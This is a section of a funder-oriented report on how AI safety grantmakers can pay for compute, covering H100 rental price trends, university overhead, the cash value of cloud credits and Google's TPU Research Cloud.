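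Reserving 64 linked H100s for a year at $2.79 per GPU-hour would have cost a funder about $1.56 million, or four average SFF grants, though a buyer that small might have paid a higher rate. Renting by the hour at CoreWeave's $4.76 would have been cheaper if grantees used the reserved GPUs less than 59% of the time, assuming CoreWeave had GPUs to rent. Reaching 59% would take about 24 studies a year the size of the larger fine-tuning example. Few safety funders support that many, so most would do better to pay for a guaranteed share of a larger cluster than to reserve their own.

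## How GPU rental prices fell from 2024 and rose again from late 2025

A funder who signed a one-year contract for 64 H100s in October 2025 would have paid about $950,000. Six months later the same contract cost about $1.35 million, and the difference is roughly one average SFF grant. A grantee who rented by the hour saw quite different prices over the same months, because sellers offer GPUs on three main kinds of terms:

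- **On-demand list price.** This is the hourly rate a cloud company posts on its website.
- **Marketplace offer.** On sites such as Vast.ai, independent owners rent out idle GPUs. These offers are usually the cheapest and the least dependable.
- **One-year contract.** The customer agrees privately with a seller to pay for every hour of the year, typically with 25% in advance.

SemiAnalysis estimates that most of the GPU rental market consists of contracts of six months or longer. Prices for these contracts are rarely public, so the easiest rates to find cover the smaller, short-term part of the market.

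### From the 2023 peak to April 2026

The table gives H100 prices per GPU-hour from SemiAnalysis, which combines posted prices with a survey of buyers and sellers. The ranges cover the middle half of prices. The composite index combines list, marketplace and contract prices into one number.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
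| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Spring 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Late 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Spring 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint of the price range for one-year contracts fell 44%, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. It rose back to $2.35 by March 2026 and $2.40 in April. The early figures are consistent with SF Compute's claim that its competitors charged $2.79 for a one-year contract.

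Posted prices fell further. AIMultiple, which tracks cloud companies' price pages, found that the median H100 rate dropped from over $7 in early 2024 to under $3 in 2026. On Vast.ai, a July 2025 promotion brought the server version of the H100 down to $1.49, according to IntuitionLabs.

### Why prices fell

The GPUs ordered during the shortage eventually arrived. Newer cloud companies had bought many of them, and until late 2025 they had more than customers wanted to rent. An idle GPU loses value almost as fast as a busy one, so these companies cut prices to keep their machines rented before the next generation came out.

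In June 2025 AWS cut its on-demand price for H100s by 44%, and Cudo Compute, a much smaller seller, reportedly went down to $1.80 per GPU-hour. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, however, has charged the same $12.29 per GPU-hour for its eight-GPU H100 server since December 2023, according to IntuitionLabs.

NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, also pushed prices down, because they do the same work at a lower cost and buyers expected H100s to become less attractive. This was probably the smaller factor, since about three-quarters of the fall in one-year prices had happened by the end of 2024, before Blackwell chips were widely available to rent.

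### Why they rose again

SemiAnalysis attributes the price rise to inference, the running of trained models to answer users. In late 2025, companies began to use open-weight models much more heavily, and H100s run many of those models well enough. Coding agents, which call a model repeatedly during long tasks, then added a great deal of demand. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter, and SemiAnalysis attributes much of that growth to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

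Supply tightened at the same time. The price of computer memory soared in January 2026, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters. AI companies that already had H100s renewed their contracts, so those GPUs did not return to the market.

By March, it was nearly impossible to rent H100s on any terms. SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s, and half of the providers had none left. Customers with on-demand machines held on to them despite price increases. Some sellers went back to 2023 terms. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that CoreWeave raised prices by 20% and extended its minimum contract from one year to three.

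SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange GPU deals, so it benefits when people worry about supply. Other sources confirm the direction of the change but not always its size:

- TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* relays Chinese sources who thought the rise since October 2025 was milder than 40%.
- The data firm Ornn measured a 35% increase between January and the autumn of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.
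- Silicon Data's H100 price went from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, as World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* reports. That is an increase of about half.

### List prices in autumn 2026

List prices rose later. IntuitionLabs checked the sellers' own price pages on October 10, 2026, and compared them with earlier values.

| Seller and product | Earlier price | October 2026 | Change |
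|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda, eight-GPU server | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 | +33% |
| Runpod, single server-type H100 | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 | +21% |
| Nebius, server-type H100 | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 | +17% |
| AWS, eight-GPU server, prepaid block | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 | +15% |
| CoreWeave, eight-GPU server | $6.16 (2025) | $6.16 | none |
| Azure, eight-GPU server | $12.29 (December 2023) | $12.29 | none |

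Nebius told customers about its price increase, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the same figures. Some of the cheapest sellers raised prices the most. Hyperbolic raised its price from $1.50 to about $3.19 within ten weeks, according to Spheron, a competitor.

Marketplace prices are harder to determine. On the day IntuitionLabs checked Vast.ai, single server-type H100s started at about $1.68, but that offer came from a host Vast.ai had not verified. The plug-in version started at about $2.37.

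H100 prices fell little, if at all, later in the autumn, although newer chips got cheaper. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 at $2.95 in the week to November 28, up 2.1% from the previous week. That month, an executive at an inference company said that multi-year prices for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips had dropped 30–40% within weeks, according to reporting by The Information relayed in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*.

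The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that a US export rule suddenly left Asian data centers needing other customers for B300s they had planned to rent to Chinese companies. This was one cause of a 7% fall in the B300 price in under a month, from $7.72 to $7.19, on an index from the start-up Liquid Compute, which tracks more than 200 data center companies. Even after the fall, the price was higher than the $4.55 recorded a year earlier.

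Some AI companies had also rented more GPUs than they needed and were reselling the time, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. Three index providers still considered rental prices fairly stable, according to the same early December article. Their data come mostly from newer cloud companies and could miss price changes at AWS, Google and Microsoft.

### Why the indexes disagree

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, or 29% higher. Advertised rates leave out the discounts that customers often negotiate. The gaps between price measures can be even wider for newer chips. In late November, the B300 rented for $10.85 an hour according to EconoTimes and $7.19 according to The Business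 Times.

On-demand sellers tend to leave their prices unchanged for months, even after they run out of machines. SemiAnalysis' composite index therefore did not reflect the shortage. It slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while the price of one-year contracts rose 38%.

Indexes also differ in how they combine sellers' prices. SemiAnalysis gives extra weight to the large clouds, whose list prices are high and slow to change. It phases in new survey results and rejects sudden jumps, which keeps out errors but makes the index slow to react. AIMultiple uses a median of posted prices, so its figure can move when a seller joins or leaves. Its median for older GPUs rose in early 2026, which AIMultiple attributed to sampling noise because only one or two sellers still listed each model.

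If a funder follows only one number, I would make it the one-year contract price.

Contract prices rose sharply between January and March 2026, before AWS, Runpod and Nebius raised their list prices between August and October. One cycle is weak evidence that list prices follow contract prices, but SemiAnalysis also finds that they usually do.

Most grant budgets should use the list price rather than the contract price, however, because a team that rents by the hour will pay the list price. For these grants, a funder should check the list prices of two or three sellers with suitable machines and ask whether any are available. The transaction index is useful for checking whether a negotiated quote is fair.

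Linked servers cost more per GPU-hour than any of these medians. Lambda lists clusters of 16 or more H100s at $5.54 to $6.16 per GPU-hour, compared with $3.99 for a single eight-GPU server. The larger fine-tuning study would cost $75,000 to $83,000 on one of those clusters, close to the earlier AWS estimate of $81,000.

### What $100,000 bought

The next table shows how many H100-hours $100,000 would buy on demand, under contract and on a marketplace. The on-demand row uses AIMultiple's median of over $7 for the peak, the middle of SemiAnalysis' range ($2.60) for October 2025, and the advertised median of $3.53 for the latest figure. These prices come from different samples, so the row is only a rough guide. The contract row uses $3.05, $1.70 and $2.40, and the marketplace row uses the Vast.ai prices of $1.49 and $1.68.

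| Terms | At the peak | Around October 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | under 14,300 (early 2024) | 38,500 | 28,300 (October 2026) |
| One-year contract | 32,800 (early 2023) | 58,800 | 41,700 (April 2026) |
| Cheapest marketplace offer | – | 67,100 (July 2025) | 59,500 (October 2026) |

At median on-demand rates, $100,000 would have paid for the GPU time of about one large fine-tuning study when prices peaked, almost three in October 2025 and two in October 2026, if the team could find linked servers at those rates. At Lambda's cluster rates, the team could afford only one.

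A single grant of this size is too small to get the contract rate in the table, which looks like the best deal among the dependable options. Renting one eight-GPU server for a year cost about $119,000 even at the October 2025 low, and about $168,000 in April 2026. The team would also have to keep the server busy all year. A funder could get these rates by signing one contract on behalf of several grantees.

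Delays leave cash grants more exposed to price rises. At Lambda's prices, a team that planned to start in 2025 but had to wait until October 2026 for hiring or ethics approval would get a quarter fewer GPU-hours from the same grant. A funder can protect grantees by keeping some money in reserve to cover price rises, or by letting them prepay for GPU time when the grant starts.

### Falling prices and the case for owning GPUs

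People can use falling prices to argue for or against a nonprofit buying its own GPUs. The argument for buying is that companies sell their old hardware when newer chips arrive. Most safety researchers don't need the newest chips, so a nonprofit could buy used A100s or H100s cheaply and run them for years.

The argument against buying GPUs is that anyone can rent the same chips cheaply, without paying for repairs or losing money as the hardware depreciates. Suppose a nonprofit bought an eight-GPU H100 server in mid-2023. At the one-year contract rate then, it would have expected to avoid about $641,000 in rent over three years. A renter who signed a new one-year contract each summer would have paid about $515,000, so owning avoided about 20% less rent than the nonprofit had expected.

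Both arguments depend on the same prices. A used server is worth roughly what its owner can still earn by renting it out, minus running costs, so used hardware and rental tend to be cheap at the same time. Falling prices alone don't show whether buying is better than renting. That depends on the price of the hardware relative to the rent it replaces, as in the break-even calculation below.

The 2026 rise weakened the argument for renting. A nonprofit that still had its 2023 server in the spring of 2026 was avoiding $168,000 a year in rent, compared with $119,000 at the October 2025 low. The venture firm a16z, using Ornn's data, found that every GPU it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than an owner would have budgeted by assuming an even decline in rent over a six-year life.

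But the rise also made servers more expensive to buy. New servers cost more because of the memory shortage, and companies that renewed their H100 contracts kept those machines off the used market. Published prices for used H100 servers are scarce. In September 2026, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reported an asking price of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server in China, equal to 40 months of rent at the highest local rate. This is one quote from a market where export controls inflate hardware prices, so it is a poor guide to what an American or British nonprofit would pay.

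The surplus in late 2026 could make hardware cheaper again, but not yet at a scale useful to safety funders. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs note about an unusual number of used B300 systems for sale. New ones cost $770,000 to $1.2 million each in the US, so used ones would be too expensive for most nonprofits even at a steep discount.

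Renters may benefit sooner. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and only 23% wanted to buy, according to NOWnews. A funder that needs a few dozen GPUs for several months could ask brokers about taking over part of a contract from a company that rented too many. The funder would need to check who is responsible if the machines fail and whether the original seller allows the transfer.

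Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that rising rents are pushing start-ups into three-year contracts and into buying chips. Long contracts and purchases at 2026 prices are riskier for a nonprofit. A start-up with growing revenue may be able to absorb a bad three-year deal, but a nonprofit that overpays has fewer GPU-hours to give its researchers until the contract ends.

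## Giving cash for compute

Funders usually give cash for compute through a compute line, the part of a grant budget that covers GPU rental and API queries. In the worked example below, $200,000 buys between 21,600 and 50,100 H100-hours, depending on the university's overhead and the seller.

### From application to spending

In its 2025 call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million over five months on grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists "research expenses" as a separate type of grant that could pay for cloud compute, API queries and data from human participants. Other types covered new academic labs, new organizations and whole projects with salaries. Open Philanthropy expected to decide some research-expenses grants faster than the rest, and it encouraged graduate students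 who needed more compute to apply.

Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy then invited the strongest to send a research plan, timeline and budget. For small grants, it expected to need only those documents and a short video call.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Reply to the expression of interest | 2 weeks |
| Applicant writes the full proposal | up to 6 weeks |
| Decision | about 2 months |
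| Payment to a US university | 50 days |
| Total | about 5½ months |

The first three rows come from the call. The payment time is the 2024 median in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, which also gives 22 days for individuals and US nonprofits and 76 days for universities outside the US. The timetable lengthened slightly while the call was open. The original text of Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) set a target of a decision within two months of the application, but the later version counts the two months from the full proposal.

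According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, grantees can't use grant money for anything they bought before the grant's effective date, which is normally the day the last party signs. A team that wants to lock in a GPU price before then has to risk its own money, although it can ask Coefficient for a specific effective date. Grantees have to return whatever they haven't spent or committed by the termination date, unless they get an extension. A purchase order counts as a commitment, so a team with money left over can order a block of GPU time in the final month.

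Coefficient doesn't ask for formal written reports by default, and its staff commonly check in with grantees every six months. A funder that works this way may never learn what its grantees pay for compute. It could ask each grantee which seller they used, what they paid per GPU-hour and how many hours they bought. This would take a few minutes and help with the next grantee's budget.

### What Coefficient Giving has offered since

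The call closed in April 2025, though Open Philanthropy accepted some late submissions and was still considering full proposals that autumn. The programs it has promoted since then are mostly for other applicants. In March 2026 its two rolling programs were for capacity building and for people moving into AI safety careers, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), a summary of a funding seminar at Ohio State University. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, is for founders. Its smallest grants are $200,000 to $2 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and founders can ask for more within months if the work goes well.

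A professor who just needed $100,000 of GPU time had a more obvious place to apply in 2025. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient takes general applications but usually finds grantees through its own research.

Existing grantees are in a much better position. Coefficient Giving is encouraging strong grantees to ask for larger compute budgets. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving has also become faster, at least for its favorite projects. It approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation, though a small team shouldn't plan around that speed.

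### The case for cash

With cash, a researcher can choose a different seller for each experiment. The smaller interpretability study described earlier needs 900 GPU-hours and can run entirely on single GPUs. It would cost about $2,100 on Vast.ai's plug-in H100s, at $2.37 an hour, compared with $5,400 at AWS's rate. The same team could then rent linked servers from AWS for the larger fine-tuning study.

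Cash also lets a team leave a seller that raises its price or runs out of machines. But large clouds charge roughly 9 cents a gigabyte to take data out, so moving the 12.3 terabytes of recordings from the interpretability study would cost about $1,100. A team should therefore keep bulky data with a seller it expects to stay with.

The best argument for cash may be that it can pay for people as well as GPUs. Suppose a team has budgeted $400,000 for training runs at the median speed in Khandelwal's tests, which was 2.3 times slower than the best. An engineer who found the best settings would cut the bill by $226,000, which is more than many academic research engineers earn in a year. The real saving would probably be smaller, since a competent team would start with better settings than the median. But a team with $400,000 of cloud credits couldn't use them to hire the engineer.

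A team can trade off compute against staff only if its grant covers both. Open Philanthropy's form for research expenses had no space for salaries, and its grantees need approval for significant budget changes. A funder that wants teams to make this trade-off should give them one budget for compute and staff, and let them move money between the two without asking.

### Indirect costs

Indirect costs, or overhead, are a university's charge for general expenses such as buildings and administration. Coefficient Giving limits them to 10% of direct costs for universities, which it calls non-negotiable, and typically to 15% for other organizations. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* gives the example of a $100 grant that includes $10 of overhead, which breaks the rule because $10 is 11% of the remaining $90. A university can therefore take at most $18,182 in overhead from a $200,000 award.

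Without a cap, overhead can be several times higher, since large US research universities often have federal overhead rates of 50–60%. But federal rules have long excluded equipment from the calculation, so universities normally charge no overhead on a $200,000 GPU server and the full rate on $200,000 of cloud rental. At 55%, the rental costs the grant $310,000. This gives researchers a reason to buy hardware even when renting would suit them better.

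The rule also has little to do with what each option costs the university. An H100 server on campus needs a machine room, someone to maintain it, and up to 10.2 kilowatts of power, which costs about $10,700 a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. A cloud company includes all of that in its price. The university still has to check the contract and pay the invoices, but that work costs less than $110,000.

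Coefficient's cap mostly removes this problem, because it applies to all direct costs and 10% is a small charge on either option. Its rules also bar universities from taking overhead on money they pass to subcontractors. This may not lower the charge on cloud compute, because universities usually treat a cloud company as an ordinary supplier, but an applicant with a large cloud budget should ask. Some universities waive overhead on donations, so Open Philanthropy was willing to route grants through a university's gift office.

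### Purchasing rules and late payment

University purchasing rules can also limit which sellers a researcher can use. The rules vary, but large purchases typically need several quotes, and a new supplier often has to pass a contract and data-security review before the university will pay it. This can take weeks, and a marketplace that rents out strangers' machines may never pass. Many researchers end up using whichever large cloud company their university already uses. Those companies have some of the highest list prices, but the university may have negotiated a discount, so applicants should find out the actual rate before writing the budget.

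Some funders, especially public ones, pay in arrears, so the grantee spends first and claims the money back. Renting one eight-GPU H100 server from Lambda at $3.99 per GPU-hour costs about $23,000 for a 30-day month. If the grantee can claim only once a quarter, it has to cover about $69,000 before the first repayment. A university can usually afford that, but a student or a new nonprofit usually can't.

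Coefficient normally pays before the work starts. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses and makes small grants, also pays upfront by default, according to the *Rapid Grants* listing on a jobs and funding board. It has also reimbursed people on one of its courses. BlueDot's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* warns them to count only on costs that BlueDot has confirmed in writing, so anyone who rents GPUs on a personal credit card without that confirmation may not be repaid.

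### What $200,000 buys through a university

The table shows how many H100-hours a university researcher gets from a $200,000 award. It uses the October 2026 list prices for an eight-GPU server at Lambda ($3.99 per GPU-hour) and AWS ($5.97), and excludes storage costs. The 55% rate is an example of a full federal rate.

| Overhead | Left for compute | H100-hours at Lambda | H100-hours at AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
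| None | $200,000 | 50,100 | 33,500 |
| 10% | $181,800 | 45,600 | 30,500 |
| 55% | $129,000 | 32,300 | 21,600 |

Overhead of 10% reduces the GPU-hours a researcher can buy by 9%, while buying from AWS instead of Lambda reduces them by 33%. A funder that has already capped overhead should therefore focus more on where the university lets researchers buy compute. Overhead of 55% reduces GPU-hours about as much as buying from AWS does, and the two together reduce them by 57%. At AWS's price, the award would cover the larger fine-tuning study twice with 10% overhead but only once with 55%.

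A funder that wants the researcher to have the full $200,000 for compute would need to award $220,000 at 10% or $310,000 at 55%.

After 10% overhead, the team could also afford a one-year contract for an eight-GPU server, which costs $168,000 at April 2026 prices. The contract provides 70,080 GPU-hours, far more than the same money would buy at Lambda's on-demand price. But it is cheaper only if the team uses at least 60% of those hours, which is enough for 31 of the smaller fine-tuning studies. Few teams run that many experiments in a year, so most should pay the higher hourly price.

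The table's figures also hold only if the money arrives before prices change. At AWS's August 2026 price of $5.19 per GPU-hour, $200,000 without overhead would have bought 38,500 hours. By October it would have bought 13% fewer, so a two-month delay would have reduced the compute by more than the capped overhead does.

### Protecting the value of a cash grant

**A compute reserve.** The funder can hold some money back and add to grantees' compute budgets when prices rise. A $200,000 grant that budgeted for 38,500 hours at AWS's August price would have needed another $30,000 by October to buy the same hours. Sharing one reserve among many grantees helps with projects that overrun, since others will spend less than planned. It doesn't help much with prices, which tend to rise for everyone at once, so the funder has to hold enough for the whole group. For ten such grants, that would have been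 $300,000.

A funder could write the assumed price per GPU-hour into the budget and, if the seller's quote is more than 10% higher on the day the money arrives, pay the difference up to a limit. However, holding a $300,000 reserve for these payments would leave the funder with less money for grants, enough for one and a half more at $200,000 each.

**Staged payments.** A funder can also pay part of the grant at the start and the rest once the team knows more about what it needs. Resolution, a new alignment research organization, has a grant like this from Coefficient, with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and compute needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The first half of a $200,000 grant could pay for pilots and timing tests to show how much compute the final runs need.

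Paying in stages can also cause delays. The Mott Foundation's *Grant Acceptance and Payments* describes an arrangement common outside AI safety, in which later payments on multiyear grants generally wait until the foundation has approved an interim report. If that wait were as long as the wait for a first payment to a US university, a team might have no GPUs for seven weeks. A team that has received only half its money also can't safely sign a one-year contract. The funder can avoid the gap by starting the second payment when the team has spent about half of the first.

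**A regranting body that buys for many grantees.** Ten teams with $200,000 each would get about 501,000 H100-hours in total at Lambda's on-demand price. One organization that spent the same $2 million at the April contract price of $2.40 an hour would get about 833,000. As with the single server, the contract saves money only if the teams use more than 60% of the hours. Ten teams are more likely to do that than one, because they are busy at different times.

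If the regranting body pays the seller directly, the money never passes through a university, so no university charges overhead on it or reviews the supplier. The regranting body will need staff to negotiate contracts, manage accounts and shut down forgotten jobs. Coefficient doesn't let a grantee charge overhead on money it passes to subgrantees, so the regranting body should budget for those salaries as direct costs. Researchers also lose some of the freedom that made cash attractive, because they have to use whichever machines the organization rents.

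Larger funders can group projects themselves. Schmidt Sciences is considering this for some research on overseeing very capable AI systems and expects to support shared compute where it helps, according to Oregon State University's notice about the call, *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*.

**Quick top-ups.** Some teams need only a few thousand dollars to finish a project. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* offers up to $20,000, with an application that takes about 15 minutes and a decision in about five days. It has awarded $4.3 million across 1,359 grants, an average of about $3,200, although that total also includes travel, events and living costs. The first 77 grants, described in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, were smaller. Most paid for compute and API credits, typically a few hundred dollars each. At Lambda's price, $300 buys 75 H100-hours, enough to test an idea on a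 small model. BlueDot also found that some of its most valuable grants were not for compute.

Manifund can also decide within days, and *Find Funding Fast* (2026) recommends AISTOF, which focuses on urgent gaps. These funders are most useful when a team has a deadline. In the larger fine-tuning study, the extra experiments for reviewers need 1,500 GPU-hours, which cost about $9,000 at AWS's price. A quick grant could cover that while the paper is still under review, but the 2025 call would have taken months.

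## Cloud and API credits from vendors, including Google's TPU Research Cloud

A funder can ask a cloud or AI company to donate compute, either as credits or as a temporary loan of the company's own machines. This may be the cheapest compute a funder can get, but a credit is usually worth less than its face value. In the example below, $100,000 of AWS credit replaces between about $40,000 and $100,000 of cash, depending on the project.

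### Why vendors give credits

Lending an idle GPU costs its owner very little. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 server at full power costs about 15 cents per GPU-hour, while AWS charges $5.97. A $100,000 credit might therefore cost AWS about $2,600 in electricity if it has spare machines, but most of the $100,000 if paying customers are waiting for them. Vendors have the most reason to give credits when GPUs are plentiful, which is when researchers need them least.

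Vendors also get something in return. When AWS joined the UK-led Alignment Project, its managing director for the UK public sector said free credits would let researchers stress-test AI models and help build trust in the technology, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Google asks people who borrow its chips for detailed feedback on them.

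Credits also turn research teams into customers. In Google's *Researcher Spotlight*, a collection of testimonials, InstaDeep's research head says that Google's free TPUs quickly became the main infrastructure for all the company's research. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used them as its primary infrastructure for two years. Both got a lot of research out of the arrangement, but a team that relies this heavily on free TPUs will find it hard to leave Google when the free access ends.

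### How a credit differs from a dollar

Most credits expire. Google gives researchers 365 days to use its cloud research credits after redeeming them, and they have to email the company before then to request an extension. A year is enough for most projects, since the median project in Hao's survey took 123 days. But a professor who redeems the credits and then spends six months hiring a student has only about six months left to use them.

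Having credits doesn't guarantee access to a GPU. Cloud companies set quotas on how many chips of each type a customer may use, and new accounts often start with a quota of zero for the scarcest chips. Even a customer with enough quota may find that every machine is taken.

Some credits exclude expensive hardware. Google's free-tier credits for new customers don't cover GPUs or TPUs, according to Manning's *Appendix C. Using Google Cloud TPUs*, part of a programming book. Google's TPU Research Cloud covers the TPUs, but users pay for everything else.

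Moving to a new cloud also takes work. Someone has to copy the data, rewrite the scripts that launch jobs and learn the new system. If that takes an engineer a week, at an assumed cost of $3,000, the move costs 60% of the value of a $5,000 credit but 3% of a $100,000 one. Many credits are small. At the University of British Columbia, for example, faculty, PhD students and postdocs can get up to $5,000 in credits from Google, according to UBC's *Google Cloud Platform*. Small credits are most useful to teams that already work on that cloud.

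### What $100,000 of credit is worth

At October 2026 list prices, $100,000 of AWS credit buys about 16,750 H100-hours. The same amount of credit at Azure buys about 8,140 hours, because Azure charges $12.29 per GPU-hour. With $100,000 in cash, a team could get about 25,060 hours from Lambda at $3.99. A rough formula for the value of a credit is:

cash value = face value × (price at a cheaper seller ÷ vendor's list price) × share of the credit spent before it expires

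The cheaper seller's machines have to be able to do the job, so the answer varies a lot between projects. The figures in the table apply only if the team spends the whole AWS credit.

| Type of job | Cheaper seller | Price per GPU-hour | Cash value of $100,000 AWS credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPUs | Vast.ai, plug-in H100 | $2.37 | $39,700 |
| One eight-GPU server | Lambda | $3.99 | $66,800 |
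| Two or more linked servers | Lambda cluster | $5.54–6.16 | $92,800–103,200 |

Credits from a large cloud company suit the larger fine-tuning study because it needs linked servers. A funder should pay cash for the interpretability study, which runs on single GPUs, and save the credits for another team.

A credit's expiry date can matter as much as price. If a team with an eight-GPU project spends only three-quarters of its credit before it expires, the credit is worth about $50,000. The AWS price used here is for blocks of time that customers book and pay for in advance, so a funder should check that the credit covers these bookings.

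University overhead reduces the advantage of cash over credits. Universities usually charge no overhead on donated credits because no money passes through their accounts. After 55% overhead, a $100,000 cash grant leaves about $64,500 for compute, which buys 16,170 hours at Lambda, slightly fewer than the AWS credit provides. With overhead capped at 10%, the grant buys 22,800 hours and is clearly better than the credit.

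Free credit is still worth having on top of a cash grant, but cutting the grant by the credit's face value is a mistake. If a team needs one eight-GPU server and pays no overhead, replacing $100,000 of its cash with $100,000 of AWS credit reduces its compute budget by a third.

### Google's TPU Research Cloud

Google has lent its TPUs to outside researchers for years through the TPU Research Cloud (TRC), originally called the TensorFlow Research Cloud. Participants get temporary use of TPUs rather than a dollar balance. Google appears to have stopped taking new applications in mid-2026.

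Anyone can sign up for the TPU Research Cloud, and Google invites approved applicants on a rolling basis, according to its *FAQ*. In late 2024, applicants entered only a name, an email address, an organization, a job title and a country on the sign-up form, *Accelerate your research with the TPU Research Cloud*. Participants have included PhD students, InstaDeep's research team and a tenth-grade student in Canada. When Google started the program, it offered a separate program to businesses that wanted to keep their research private, according to Google Research's *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*.

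Google had closed the sign-up form for its TPU Research Cloud by the end of May 2026. An older copy of the program's home page had an "Apply now" link, which Google had removed by late August. Google still describes the program as active, so this may be a pause, but a funder shouldn't plan on new grantees getting in.

Google has also stopped taking proposals for a related program, its 2026 TPU research awards. The deadline was June 30, according to *2026 Google Awards for ML Research and Education with TPUs*. Applicants sent one or two pages with a basic budget, and Google expected successful projects to release their work under an open-source license.

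#### What Google lends

The program has a pool of more than 1,000 TPU devices. Each participant gets a quota for particular TPU generations and can use it within minutes of accepting the invitation. Google calls the quota temporary but gives no standard length. awesomeskills.dev's *TRC TPU all-in-one (AI-delegated edition)*, a user's guide from June 2026, says that the quota usually lasts 30 days and works only in one named data center zone. It adds that part of the quota may be for "spot" machines, which Google can take back at any time. The guide is unofficial, so participants should go by their approval email.

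Manning puts the price of a v4-8, a fourth-generation machine with four TPU chips, at about $13 an hour. At that price, 30 days of continuous use would cost about $9,400. That is almost three times the average BlueDot rapid grant, although a machine that Google can reclaim without notice is worth less.

Having a quota doesn't guarantee that a machine will be available. In *Availability of TPUv3 for TRC participants*, the user gzhu06 describes getting "no capacity" messages for several days while trying to get a v3-256, which has 128 chips, after months in which the program had worked well. The reply on Google's forum advised contacting the program's support team with a timeline and a list of requirements.

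Participants pay for storage and for a small ordinary computer to control the TPUs. Google says these costs are generally minimal, but they can still keep people out. In *Student researcher blocked*, an undergraduate in Bangladesh doing interpretability research on Google's Gemma 2 model describes getting a quota for recent TPUs. The student had no international credit card, so Google's billing system blocked them from starting a machine or creating storage for the model's activations. They had also applied for Google's research credits, which take four to six weeks to arrive. If the quota lasted the usual 30 days, most or all of it would have expired by then.

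A funder could have solved this problem cheaply by letting approved students use its billing account, with a spending limit. At the storage price used earlier, keeping one layer's activations from the interpretability study (4.1 terabytes) costs about $100 a month, so a few hundred dollars could make thousands of dollars' worth of free TPUs usable.

#### What participants must do, and what they have produced

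Participants agree to publish their research in some form, such as a paper, open-source code or a blog post. They also have to give Google feedback, accept its terms and follow its AI principles. Google suggests that papers include the words "Research supported with Cloud TPUs from Google's TPU Research Cloud (TRC)" or something similar, so anyone assessing the program can search for that phrase.

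The *Researcher Spotlight* page includes several open language models. Two researchers built Cedille, a French model, by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. The Canadian tenth-grader and a small team fine-tuned the same model on open-source code to make a programming assistant called CodeGenX.

Ruiqi Zhong, then a PhD student at Berkeley, used free compute to test whether larger language models are worse than smaller ones on any particular examples. Two models of the same size that differed only in their random seeds could disagree on 8% of examples, which was more than the 2.5% improvement from using the larger model. Zhong therefore trained ten models of each size from scratch and fine-tuned each of them five times, more repeats than most academics could pay for. The larger models were worse on 1–4% of examples across many datasets.

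Work aimed directly at AI safety is harder to find. Yang Song, a Stanford PhD student, lists AI safety among the applications of his research, but his main result with TRC was a new method for generating images. Google selected these stories, so they don't show how many participants got little done. The program has a much better record on open models and general machine learning than on safety, though safety researchers benefit from having open models to study.

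### What TPUs make hard

Most safety researchers write their code in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and run it on NVIDIA GPUs. TRC participants can also use PyTorch, as well as TensorFlow, Julia or JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. They can't use their TPU quota through Vertex, Google's managed AI service, so they have to set up the machines themselves.

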